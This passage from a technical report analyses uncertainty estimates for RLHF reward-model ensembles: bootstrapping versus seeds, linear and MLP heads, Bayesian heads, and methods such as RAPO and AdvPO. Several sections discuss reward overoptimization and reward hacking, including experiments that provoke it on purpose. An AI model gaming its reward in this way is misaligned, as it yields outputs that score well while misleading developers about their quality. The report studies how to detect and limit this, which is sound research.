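1 / √(n · p · (1 − p)) = 1 / √(10 · 0.7 · 0.3) ≈ 0.69.

The approximation is accurate even for ten comparisons. The exact value is 0.71, leaving out the 3% of resamples in which A wins every time and the log-odds are infinite. One standard deviation either side of 0.85 corresponds to a probability between 54% and 82%. With a hundred comparisons and seventy wins, the spread would fall to 0.22 while the estimated probability stayed at 70%. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should behave this way, shrinking as data is added even though raters still disagree.

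Real preference datasets often contain only one comparison per pair, so the ten comparisons here stand for ten similar pairs that the network treats alike. A large network can fit the same comparisons in many ways, so different seeds produce some spread, but that spread comes from the training run and not from the sample of comparisons. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) models each member's error as the sum of a data error, shared by all members trained on the same dataset, and its own optimization error. In this model, the spread across seeds measures only the optimization error.

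Bootstrapping makes the data error visible but doesn't remove it. If raters are really split and A's seven wins were luck, the bootstrapped members will still centre on roughly 0.85, because every resample comes from the same ten comparisons. Their average is no better than a single model's score, but their spread of 0.69 gives the developer a fair indication of how far off that score could be.

Resampling misses other errors. If A wins all ten comparisons, every resample contains ten wins for A. With any penalty that keeps the margin finite, all the members learn the same margin and the spread is zero again, even though a response that only 80% of raters prefer would win all ten about 11% of the time. A bias that runs through the whole dataset, such as the preference for longer summaries, also appears in every resample. *A Variational View on Bootstrap Ensembles as Bayesian Inference* (2020)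 cites a more general criticism, that bootstrapped networks tend to miss the uncertainty that existed before any data arrived, which Bayesian statisticians represent with a prior distribution.

### Two ways to draw the sample

The chance that a given comparison is missing from a resample is (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as N grows. Each member therefore trains on about 63% of the distinct comparisons. A developer can get a similar effect without resampling by multiplying each comparison's loss by a random weight. A simple way is to draw a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability for every comparison and member, which leaves each member with about half of the data.

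The two methods produce about the same spread despite the difference between 63% and 50%. When the weights change a little, the fitted margin of member k moves by approximately

Σ (w_ik − 1) · I_i,

where w_ik is the weight of comparison i for that member and I_i is the influence of the comparison on the margin. The spread is then proportional to the standard deviation of the weights. Drawing with replacement gives each comparison an average weight of 1 and a variance close to 1. Weights of 0 or 2 have exactly the same mean and a variance of 1, and in the example above they again give 0.69.

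This result holds only to first order, and the methods differ where data are scarce. Weights of 0 or 2 remove all three of A's losses for one member in eight, while resampling does so for about one in thirty-five. Members trained with weights of 0 or 2 will therefore more often predict a preference with certainty when the raters disagreed.

### From video clips to summaries

Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought this design to preference learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using simulated robots and Atari games. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips and asked which behaviour was better. They then trained three reward predictors, each on a sample drawn with replacement from these comparisons and equal in size to the full dataset. They also held out a fraction 1/e of the data to validate each predictor, the same share that a resample omits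 on average.

Christiano and colleagues normalized the three predictors' outputs separately and averaged them to get the agent's reward. They used disagreement among the predictors to choose which clips to show people next, but did not penalize it in the reward. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, had each predictor forecast which clip a person would prefer, and sent people the pairs on which the forecasts varied most.

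Christiano and colleagues call choosing pairs by predictor disagreement a crude approximation, and report that in some tasks it made performance worse than choosing pairs at random. Gleave and Irving later said it helped in around three quarters of tasks. Neither result isolates the effect of the bootstrap. When Christiano and colleagues tried a single predictor, they also had to switch to random pairs, because measuring disagreement takes more than one predictor. They did not test three predictors trained on identical data.

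Their predictors were small networks, with two layers of 64 units each for the robots. They were trained from scratch, so every weight started out different in every member, unlike in a fine-tuning ensemble.

Gleave and Irving (2022) brought the design to language models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They gave each copy of a small pretrained model from DeepMind's Gopher family a randomly initialized head and trained every copy on human comparisons between summaries, mostly from the TL;DR dataset. For each copy, they randomly assigned each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 during the first pass through the data and kept that weight in later passes.

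Gleave and Irving fine-tuned the entire network of every member, and they point out that the parameters of all layers will therefore tend to differ by the end. Other accounts sometimes mistake this for an ensemble of heads on one shared model, which is easy to do because the abstract mentions members "differing in the initialization of their final layer". The results are evidence about full copies trained on bootstrapped data, so they do not show how lightweight heads on a frozen backbone perform.

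### Choosing 4,096 labels

In *active learning*, an algorithm chooses which examples people should label next. Gleave and Irving tested it with a 417-million-parameter model and a pool of 92,858 comparisons whose labels they initially hid. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of one, until the model had 4,096 labels. They compared four ways of picking that one:

- at random;
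- *uncertainty sampling*, which picks the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 50%;
- *Thompson sampling*, which picks a random member of the ensemble and takes the data point to which that member assigns the highest reward;
- the variance of the members' predicted probabilities, which is close to what Christiano and colleagues had done.

Across five training seeds, none of the other methods significantly outperformed random choice. The same was true when Gleave and Irving tested the models on summaries of news articles, which the training data did not include.

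They suggest, plausibly, that uncertainty sampling failed because raters are much more divided on some pairs of summaries than on others. A probability near 50% often means that the raters are split, and one more label on such a pair teaches the model little. But selecting by variance between members was supposed to avoid this problem, and it did no better.

The experiment also left little room for any method to show an advantage. Even models of this size trained on the full dataset agreed with raters on only about 62% of test comparisons. Gleave and Irving note that the test may underestimate what active learning could do with newly written pairs of summaries, since the algorithm had to choose from existing pairs.

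### Testing the spread against a known answer

Active learning can fail even when the spread is informative, because the selection rule may be poor or all the comparisons may be about equally useful. So Gleave and Irving also tested the spread directly. They trained a reward model on the full human dataset and used it as an oracle. For each comparison, they drew artificial labels from the oracle's probability that one summary wins. They then trained ensembles on a subset of these labels. Because the oracle's probabilities are known, the aleatoric uncertainty is also known, and the rest of the gap between ensemble and oracle is error.

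They measured this error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's predicted probabilities and the oracle's, and the spread as the variance of the members' probabilities. The Spearman rank correlation between the two rose from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42, where 1 would mean that spread and error rank the comparisons identically and 0 that the rankings are unrelated. Even a correlation of 0.36 corresponds to only about 13% of the variance in the error (0.36² ≈ 0.13). Larger models did modestly better.

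Bootstrapping gave a slightly higher average correlation than seeds alone, but the confidence intervals overlapped at all three model sizes tested (117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters). The number of members mattered more than bootstrapping. This is partly to be expected, because small samples give noisy estimates. For normally distributed scores, a standard deviation estimated from 3 members is typically off by almost half its value, and one estimated from 42 by about a tenth.

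Gleave and Irving extrapolate that thousands of members might be enough, which seems optimistic. If extra members help mainly by making the spread less noisy, 42 members already provide most of that benefit, and the remaining error is shared across members.

They suspect that the shared pretrained model is to blame, and the T5 experiment later supported this. Fine-tuning needs few labels because each member stays close to its starting point, and they argue that this also keeps the members close to one another. They recommend training several smaller language models or building uncertainty into pretraining. If they are right, this would also explain why bootstrapping added so little. Resampling changes what members learn from the comparisons, but errors they all share from pretraining can remain however the data is resampled.

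In the same study, the average of the members' predictions was well calibrated. When the ensemble gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, the summary won about 70% of the time. The total uncertainty was therefore sound, but its division into rater noise and lack of knowledge was not, and checking calibration alone would not have revealed this.

### A bootstrap in name

More recent results with larger models look better, though resampling doesn't seem to be the reason. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of three 8-billion-parameter reward models based on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. They call the method a bootstrap ensemble, but they describe varying only the random seeds, head initializations and mini-batches, not resampling the data. In this report's terms, it is a fine-tuning ensemble. Its members have more in common than usual because each starts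 from a finished reward model and trains for only one more pass over ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity.

For aleatoric uncertainty, Lou and colleagues have each member predict a variance for every attribute alongside the mean. For epistemic uncertainty, they take the largest gap between any two members' scores. (This gap grows with the size of the ensemble, from an average of 1.7 standard deviations with three members to 2.3 with five if the scores are normally distributed, so a threshold chosen for one size doesn't carry over to another.)

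They used arithmetic problems as a stand-in for unfamiliar inputs, because language models were known to be poor at arithmetic, and found much larger gaps on these problems than on familiar inputs. They also scored responses to about 2,000 held-out prompts and discarded the responses whose gap exceeded a threshold. Accuracy was higher on the remaining responses.

This is more encouraging than a correlation of 0.36, but telling arithmetic from ordinary prompts is easier than ranking thousands of summary comparisons by error. The filtering result is closer to what a developer needs. It shows that disagreement among copies of an 8-billion-parameter model can be informative even when they start from the same reward model, but it can't show whether resampling would have helped.

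The paper's reinforcement learning results also provide little evidence about the ensemble, because the uncertainty in that experiment was the variance predicted by a single model. Penalizing uncertain responses during PPO raised the win rate against the starting model, which was 60.2% without the penalty.

### What members lose by training on less

Researchers who built fine-tuning ensembles in 2023 had good reason not to resample the data. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) had made ensembles a standard way to estimate the uncertainty of neural networks, and it trained every member on all the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argued that deep networks usually do better with more data, and that a bootstrapped member gets only 63% of the distinct examples. In their experiments, random starting weights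 and random data order were enough, and bagging made performance worse. Coste and colleagues cite this work as their reason for training all their reward models on the full dataset.

The missing data may not fully explain why bootstrapping doesn't help. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the share of distinct examples and still found no benefit over simpler ensembles. If lost data were the bootstrap's only problem, the adjustment should have revealed an advantage. Random starting weights probably already give networks trained from scratch most of the useful diversity, so resampling adds little.

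That reasoning is weaker for reward-model ensembles, because their members start out identical except for the head, so the seed creates less variation than it did among the networks that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained. The loss of accuracy also depends on how much data there is. Under the logarithmic bound of Aouad and colleagues, halving the number of comparisons lowers the useful KL divergence by at most about 0.7, which is tolerable for a developer with a large dataset.

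The case for resampling comes from situations where changing the seed doesn't make the members differ. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that bagging is a good source of diversity for a learner with no randomness of its own, such as one that solves a convex problem. In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) prove that linear regression members that differ only in their starting weights all end up with the same coefficients, however many there are. If each member instead trains on randomly perturbed labels and is pulled towards its own random starting guess (a *prior function*), a sufficiently large ensemble reproduces the exact Bayesian answer. The perturbed labels account for the uncertainty from the sample, and the random guesses add the prior uncertainty that bootstrapping alone misses.

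Dwaracherla and colleagues also object that Nixon and colleagues tested small ensembles on problems with little label noise and judged predictions for one input at a time. Suppose a two-member ensemble scores two similar pairs of responses, each containing a response A and a response B. One member predicts a 90% chance that A wins in each pair, and the other predicts 10%. The average is 50% for each pair, so a test that judges each pair separately would score this ensemble the same as one whose members both predict 50%. But the chance that A wins both pairs is 41% under the first ensemble and 25% under the second. Only the first implies that a label on one pair would be informative about the other, which matters when choosing comparisons to label.

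Dwaracherla and colleagues tested such joint predictions and found that the benefit of bootstrapping depended on how evenly the noise was distributed. On ordinary CIFAR10, a standard set of labeled images, bootstrapping gave no advantage over a well-tuned ensemble with prior functions, and weights of 0 or 2 did worse. When they corrupted a quarter of the labels in only five of the ten classes, bootstrapping improved the joint predictions, provided that each member kept 75% or 90% of the images.

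Human preferences resemble the corrupted images more than the clean ones, since raters agree on some pairs and split on others. It is therefore puzzling that Gleave and Irving found no significant improvement from bootstrapping. They treated each comparison separately when computing their correlation, so they could have missed an improvement in joint predictions. It is equally possible that errors inherited from pretraining were large enough to hide any effect of bootstrapping.

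Keeping more of the data has a price of its own, because it makes the spread too small. If each member keeps a comparison with probability q and multiplies its loss by 1/q, the variance of the weights is (1 − q)/q. For the pair with seven wins in ten, the first-order formula gives:

| Share of comparisons kept | Weight of those kept | Variance of the weights | Spread of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
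| 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 100% (seeds only) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who keeps 90% could multiply the spread by three to correct for this, but that would also triple any part of it that comes from the seeds. Weighting each comparison by a random draw from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 makes the correction unnecessary. These weights have a variance of 1 and are never exactly zero, so every member trains on every comparison, though some comparisons get very little weight. Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Gleave and Irving used this method.

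Another option is to compute the score and its uncertainty separately. The method in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* trains an ordinary ensemble on all the data and uses its average as the prediction, so accuracy stays the same. It then repeats a small part of each member's training on new data to estimate the uncertainty that the ordinary ensemble missed. A reward-model developer could likewise take scores from members trained on all the data and measure uncertainty by the spread among bootstrapped members, though this requires extra training.

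The extra training is easiest to justify when there are few comparisons. In the ten-comparison example the sampling spread is 0.69, but with 10,000 comparisons and the same share of wins it would be 0.02, too small to matter next to other errors. The extra training is also easy to justify when each member takes little compute to train, as with linear heads on a frozen backbone. Their training is convex, so resampling is one of the few ways to make them differ. They are also small enough that a developer can train hundreds on resamples and one more on the full dataset to supply the score.

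## Linear and MLP heads on one shared model

An ensemble with hundreds of members is practical only if the members share most of their computation. In a head ensemble, the backbone processes each prompt and response once, and every member is a small head that scores the same embedding. If the embedding has 4,096 numbers, a linear head has 4,096 weights, and a hundred such heads add about 400,000 weights to a backbone that may have 7 billion.

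Sharing also lets the developer use a larger reward model. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) argue that larger reward models are usually better, but that keeping several full copies of a large model in memory during reinforcement learning is impractical. They also argue that the most important uncertainty is in the head, because its weights are learned only from the preference data, whereas the backbone has learned from an enormous amount of text and its embeddings are useful for many tasks. They cite experiments on networks that had learned misleading cues. Retraining only the last layer on a smaller dataset without those cues made the networks much more robust, which suggests that their embeddings already contained the right information.

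Heads that share an embedding and a dataset are likely to give similar scores. This may limit how useful their disagreement is, even if Zhang and colleagues are right that disagreement between heads could reveal most of a reward model's errors.

### Why fully trained linear heads coincide

Suppose the developer freezes the backbone and trains only linear heads. Write z for the embedding and w for a head's weights, so that the score is w · z. Each comparison affects the loss only through d = z⁺ − z⁻, the embedding of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Developers often add L2 regularization, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, and the loss becomes

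Σ −log σ(w · dᵢ) + (λ/2) · |w|².

The penalty gives this convex loss a single minimum, so every head trained to convergence reaches the same weights, as with the linear regression members that Dwaracherla and colleagues studied. The spread of their scores is then zero for every response, including responses unlike anything in the training data.

Heads still differ if training stops early. Without the penalty, each step of gradient descent multiplies the gap between two heads along a given direction by about 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The curvature measures how tightly the comparisons constrain the heads in that direction. If ηh is 0.01, 37% of the gap remains after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. If ηh is 0.0001, 90% remains after 1,000 steps. This is sensible, because the gap closes fastest where the data are richest. But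 the spread also depends on when training stops, so training for twice as long on the same comparisons would make it smaller.

### Three heads on a backbone that trains with them

Developers can also train the backbone and the heads together, which makes the problem nonconvex again. This doesn't restore the diversity of separate copies, however. In a fine-tuning ensemble, training moves each copy's embedding along the weights of its own head. In joint training there is only one embedding, and the gradient of the average loss for the preferred response is

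−(1/K) · Σ (1 − σ(m_k)) · w_k,

where m_k is the margin under head k. Random heads in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so an early step against this gradient raises the preferred response's score by about the same amount under every head. Joint training therefore tends to produce an embedding on which the heads agree.

Even so, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, report good results with three jointly trained linear heads. All their models came from OPT, a family of open language models. The reward model and policy each had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. They ran PPO for 15 epochs to provoke overoptimization and used the lowest of the three heads' scores as the reward. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The three heads reduced the fall,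 and their gold scores, averaged over three seeds, were similar to those from three full reward models.

The heads trained for one pass over the comparisons, while the full copies trained for three. Ahmed and colleagues present the shorter training as a saving, but it may also have kept the heads from converging. The results therefore can't separate the effect of sharing a backbone from the effect of training for fewer passes.

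Ahmed and colleagues also suggest that about three heads may be optimal and that more could add noise. Another possible explanation, under the minimum rule, is that adding heads makes the reward more pessimistic even if their disagreement is no noisier. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of twenty is 1.87 below.

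Ahmed and colleagues contrast their findings with the weak correlation between spread and error that Gleave and Irving measured, and suggest that the difference comes from the more varied prompts in their own dataset. But they mistakenly describe the earlier experiment as using linear heads on a shared backbone. They also examined calibration and gold scores, not that correlation, so it is unclear whether the two sets of results conflict.

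### Pulling each head towards its own start

One simple way to make heads on a frozen model differ is to have the loss pull each head towards its own random starting weights instead of towards zero. *RewardUQ* does this in its ensemble of MLP heads. The effect is easiest to derive for linear regression, where the labels are numbers and the loss is quadratic.

Consider one direction in the embedding space and let w now be a head's weight along it. The labels have noise of variance 1, and h is the sum of the squared training inputs along this direction, so h = 0 means that the data contain nothing about it. If ŵ is the value that fits the data best, a head that starts at w₀ minimizes

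½ · h · (w − ŵ)² + ½ · λ · (w − w₀)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives a weighted average of the data's answer and the starting point:

w = (h · ŵ + λ · w₀) / (h + λ).

All the heads have the same ŵ, so they differ only through w₀. If the starting points have variance 1/λ, the variance of the trained heads is

(λ / (h + λ))² · (1/λ) = λ / (h + λ)².

A Bayesian statistician who began with a prior variance of 1/λ would be left with a variance of 1/(h + λ) after seeing the data. The heads' variance is smaller by the factor λ/(h + λ), because every head has fitted the same noisy labels. To include that noise, the developer can add fresh random noise of variance 1 to each head's labels. The best fit ŵ then varies between heads with variance 1/h, which contributes

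(h / (h + λ))² · (1/h) = h / (h + λ)².

The two contributions add up to exactly 1/(h + λ). With λ = 1, the variances are:

| Data curvature h | Different starts only | Perturbed labels only | Both, equal to the Bayesian answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

Initializing the heads differently gives the right variance where there are no data, but far too little where data are plentiful. Perturbing the labels does the reverse, and bootstrapping the comparisons has roughly the same effect as perturbing their labels. Bootstrapped linear heads that are all regularized towards zero therefore agree perfectly about directions absent from their training data, which is where a developer most needs a warning.

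Varying only the heads' starts can also change which of two responses looks more uncertain. Suppose response P has a component of 0.3 along a direction with h = 0, and response Q has a component of 2 along a direction with h = 9. The Bayesian variances of their scores are 0.09 for P and 0.4 for Q, but heads that differ only in their starts give 0.09 for P and 0.04 for Q. Such heads are better at detecting novelty than at measuring the error that a limited sample of noisy labels could cause. This may be acceptable with tens of thousands of comparisons, since the sampling error along well-covered directions is then small.

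*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recommends using both sources, in bootstrapped ensembles where each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random one, called the prior function. It supports the method with an analysis of the linear case. For a linear head, the method is the same as the pull described above. If the fixed part has weights w₀ and the trainable part has weights v, the head's weights are w = w₀ + v, so a penalty on |v|² is a penalty on |w − w₀|². The paper leaves open which prior functions suit deep networks, and that choice determines how the members behave where there are no data.

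The exact match also requires starting points with variance 1/λ. If their variance is s² instead, the heads' variance is s² · λ²/(h + λ)², so the size of their spread depends on the initialization. *RewardUQ* used a standard initialization and trained all its heads on the same unperturbed comparisons. Its spreads may still rank responses usefully, but this derivation doesn't justify trusting their absolute size.

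### The limit of infinitely many heads

With enough linear heads that differ in both ways, the spread approaches a value that one can calculate without training any of them. The calculation uses a *Bayesian linear head*, a single head with a Gaussian distribution around its trained weights, which the Laplace approximation supplies. For preference data, the curvature matrix is

H = Σ σ′(mᵢ) · dᵢ dᵢᵀ + λI,

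where mᵢ is the margin on comparison i and σ′(m) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). The standard deviation of a response's score is then

√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z).

This extends the last column of the table to all directions at once. It also has no sampling noise, whereas a standard deviation estimated from 20 heads is typically off by about 16%.

We can apply the formula to the pair of responses that raters compared ten times, with d of length 1 and λ = 1. If A won seven times, the standard deviation of the margin is about 0.55, below the 0.69 that resampling gave without a prior. Heads that differ only in their starting weights would give about 0.30. If A won all ten, resampling produced no spread, but the formula gives about 0.65 because the prior leaves some uncertainty.

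*RewardUQ* simplifies the formula by leaving out the weights σ′(mᵢ), following earlier work on choosing comparisons to label. The matrix then doesn't depend on the current head, so the developer can add each new comparison without recomputing the whole sum. But every comparison now counts as 1, when one with a margin of 0 should count as 0.25 and one with a margin of 3 as about 0.05. The simplified formula therefore overstates how much the comparisons reduce uncertainty, especially the easy ones.

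As printed in *RewardUQ*, the training loss adds λ to an average over comparisons, but the matrix H adds the same λ to a sum. For both to describe the same prior, the λ in H would have to be n times larger for n comparisons. With 62,000 comparisons, the printed formula makes the standard deviation in unseen directions about 250 times larger than the training prior implies, but leaves it almost unchanged in well-covered directions, so no single multiplier on the spread can correct the error.

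### Uncertain scores and certain margins

Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. With a linear head, a comparison depends only on the difference between the two responses' embeddings. Responses to the same prompt usually have much in common, such as their topic, and whatever they share cancels out. For example, if A has the embedding (10, 0.5) and B has (10, −0.5), their difference is (0, 1), so comparing them provides no information about the first weight.

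With λ = 1 and the simplified matrix, H has 1 and 100 on its diagonal after 99 comparisons like this one. Across the heads, A's score has a standard deviation of 10, almost all of it from the shared part, but A's margin over B has a standard deviation of only 0.1.

Measurements on real reward models show the same pattern, though less extreme. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models under identical conditions and scored the four parts of RewardBench on a scale from 1 to 20. (The paper first appeared as *Towards Reliable Alignment*, which *RewardUQ* classes among the linear-head ensembles.) The next table gives the average variance across the ten models. The last column gives the correlation these variances imply between the models' scores for the two responses, assuming both responses have the same variance.

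| Part of RewardBench | Variance of the preferred response's score | Variance of the margin | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 0.72 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

The models are about as uncertain on Reasoning as on Chat when measured by single scores, but the variance on Reasoning is about 26 times smaller when measured by margins. A developer who penalized the spread of single scores would therefore mostly penalize disagreement that doesn't affect which response wins.

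Banerjee and colleagues prove that, for small policy updates and normally distributed errors, using a distance that accounts for the covariance of the errors minimizes the risk of ending up worse than the starting policy. With the full covariance, an offset shared by every response to a prompt has no effect. In practice they lack estimates of the correlations, so their method, RAPO, uses only the variances. It centres each reward within its prompt and divides it by its variance. Because RAPO ignores the correlations, which the table shows are high, it treats disagreement about a prompt's offset as uncertainty about each response.

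It nonetheless worked better than subtracting a penalty. Using 20 reward models based on Llama 3.2 1B, they trained two policies with PPO and measured how often the trained policy scored below the starting policy on a separate reward model trained on human preferences. The radius in the next table limits how far the policy can move from the starting policy.

| Policy | Use of the ensemble | Radius 0.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 8 |
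|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Mean only | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.378 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Mean − 0.1 × variance | 0.157 | 0.203 | 0.372 |
| Pythia 1.4B | RAPO | 0.148 | 0.187 | 0.247 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mean only | 0.277 | 0.472 | 0.643 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mean − 0.1 × variance | 0.267 | 0.462 | 0.623 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RAPO | 0.070 | 0.058 | 0.047 |

Subtracting the penalty barely changed anything, as expected if the variance is similar for all responses to a prompt, because the penalty then lowers all their scores about equally. Division can still help in that case by giving less weight to prompts on which the members disagree. These figures measure only how often a policy got worse, so they don't show whether RAPO's added safety came with less improvement.

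The same three researchers tested a related method in a 2025 paper, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They multiplied the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its reward. Using ten reward models based on Gemma 2B, they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 80 times with this penalty and 80 times with an ordinary one. With the variance-weighted penalty, 5% of the policies scored below the starting policy, compared with 29% with the ordinary penalty. The method made results more consistent without significantly changing the average score, which was 0.34 with the variance-weighted penalty and 0.31 with the ordinary one.

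Part of this gain may come from a stronger penalty overall. The printed algorithm gives the ordinary penalty a fixed weight of 1, so multiplying it by the variance changes its average strength unless the variance averages about 1. A fair control would use an ordinary penalty with a fixed weight equal to the average variance.

### A formula in place of the heads

Zhang and colleagues dispense with the ensemble altogether. They take a finished reward model, collect the embeddings e of all the responses in its preference data, and calculate the uncertainty of a new response as

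b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = λI + Σ (e⁺ e⁺ᵀ + e⁻ e⁻ᵀ).

The developer can invert M once, before reinforcement learning begins, and then needs only the embedding that the reward model already computes. The value is low for responses similar to those in the data and high for unusual ones.

This looks like the Bayesian linear head, but M adds up single embeddings where H adds up differences. The distinction is clearer after rewriting each pair's contribution as

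e⁺ e⁺ᵀ + e⁻ e⁻ᵀ = ½ · (e⁺ − e⁻)(e⁺ − e⁻)ᵀ + ½ · (e⁺ + e⁻)(e⁺ + e⁻)ᵀ.

The first half is the information a comparison provides. The second half treats the sum of the two scores as known too, much as the centring penalty does. In the example above, 99 comparisons give A's score a standard deviation of 10 under H, but only 0.1 under M with b = 1. This makes M more practical for reinforcement learning, where the reward model scores one response at a time. It also means the formula measures how familiar an embedding is, and the comparisons may still leave a familiar embedding's score undetermined.

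Zhang and colleagues justify the formula with a theorem that bounds the distance between the estimated and true rewards, assuming an infinitely wide network. The bound tightens with every embedding, but no number of comparisons can limit the error along a direction that the two responses in every pair share, because changing the weights along it leaves all predicted preferences unchanged. The theorem therefore needs a convention for the zero point of the scores, in addition to the comparisons.

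Zhang and colleagues tested the formula with a reward model and policy based on LLaMA 7B and 13-billion-parameter gold models. To provoke severe overoptimization, they mislabeled 30% of the pairs and removed the KL penalty. The uncertainty generally rose as the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, roughly equal to the single model in total size, tracked the gap less closely on TL;DR, and using five didn't help. They also tried a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that can represent curved functions of the embedding. It did about as well on dialogues, but on TL;DR its uncertainty rose early, while the two scores still agreed.

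They then trained policies on human preferences, subtracting each response's uncertainty from its reward. GPT-4 judged the results, and human annotators settled ties and cases where its answers were inconsistent. On 100 TL;DR posts, the policy trained with the formula won 64% of comparisons against the policy trained with the 3-billion-parameter ensemble and lost 26%. On 200 dialogue prompts it won 39.5% and lost 31%, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. The rewards also differed in quality, because the formula's policy used a single 7-billion-parameter reward model and the other used an ensemble of smaller ones. The results support using one larger reward model with a formula, but they don't show that the formula's uncertainty is better than the ensemble's.

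Their other contribution, AdvPO, accounts for uncertainty in a head's weights across the policy's responses together. It averages the responses' embeddings, then finds the single set of plausible weights that is worst for the policy relative to a set of reference responses. Penalizing each response separately assumes that every score could be wrong in the worst way at the same time. Suppose the policy gives two responses equally often, and their embeddings relative to a reference are +1 and −1 along one uncertain direction. A weight error that overrates the first response underrates the second by the same amount, so it doesn't change the policy's average reward, but separate penalties would still lower both scores. A developer with an ensemble of heads could apply the same idea by averaging each head's scores over a batch before taking the minimum.

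On TL;DR, AdvPO won 67% of comparisons against the formula with separate penalties and lost 30%. But much of its advantage appears to come from the reference responses. It won 74% and lost 17% against AdvPO without references, but won only 55% and lost 39% against ordinary PPO with references.

The formula does not determine the scale b, so Zhang and colleagues tuned it on validation data. More recently, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the uncertainty itself using conformal prediction, which generally sets the width of an interval by checking how often intervals cover the right answer on held-out data. They use this uncertainty to reweight the training signal in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that judges each response relative to others for the same prompt. They report better calibration and less reward hacking than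 standard GRPO on three preference datasets. The usual guarantee of conformal prediction holds when new data resemble the held-out data, but a policy's responses move away from that data as the policy is optimized.

### What MLP heads add

A linear head extends the straight-line trend it learned to inputs outside the range of its training data. Suppose one number in the embedding tracks the length of an answer, and the training data contain only answers of up to 200 words, among which raters preferred the longer ones. With enough comparisons, all the linear heads learn nearly the same upward slope, so they all give a 2,000-word answer similar, very high scores. The Bayesian formula also gives a small uncertainty, because it is based on the same assumption that the trend is a straight line.

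MLP heads can fit curves. Several curves may fit the short answers equally well but diverge beyond 200 words, so the heads can give the long answer different scores. Unlike the loss for linear heads, their loss is not convex, so heads with different starting weights can also reach different solutions even after long training. Neither effect is guaranteed, because the heads have the same architecture and train on the same comparisons, and their scores may all keep rising at a similar slope.

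*RewardUQ* uses an ensemble of 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. It tests three strengths for the pull towards the random start, including zero, and selects zero in two of the ten configurations it reports. This suggests that the pull isn't always necessary for MLP heads. The heads were trained for a single pass without weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero), so their starting weights may have remained influential even without a pull towards them. How well the spread of these heads predicts errors compared with that of Bayesian heads has to be measured separately.

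### Doubt about the embedding

No head on a frozen backbone can recover a distinction that the embedding has lost. If the backbone gives the same embedding to a correct proof and a wrong one that differs only in one sign, every linear or MLP head gives both proofs the same score. All the ensemble members then predict a preference of 50%, and the Bayesian formula gives the margin an uncertainty of zero. Splitting the variance as before would attribute all of it to disagreement among raters, although any competent rater would choose the correct proof. Separately fine-tuned backbones could disagree about such a pair.

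The very small margin variance that Banerjee and colleagues measured on Reasoning could therefore mean that the members have learned which answers are correct, or that their embeddings barely distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. A developer would have to check the accuracy of the predictions to find out which.

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues includes a term for errors in the embedding. They bound this term by a constant and then drop it, since a constant doesn't affect which responses look most uncertain. But the actual error can still vary between responses, and optimization may well favor those where it is largest. Their method also trains the embedding on the same comparisons that later go into M. The formula treats the embedding as fixed, so it doesn't account for how a different sample of comparisons could have produced a different embedding.

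Starting from a better backbone reduces the error that the heads share, but their spread still doesn't show it. *RewardUQ* found that heads on a frozen backbone benefit greatly when that backbone comes from a finished reward model instead of a general language model. The finished models in its experiments, from the Skywork series, had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons. Any bias they acquired from that training is in the embedding that all 20 heads receive, and the heads' spread measures only the remaining uncertainty about how to turn that embedding into a reward.

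## LoRA adapters as ensemble members

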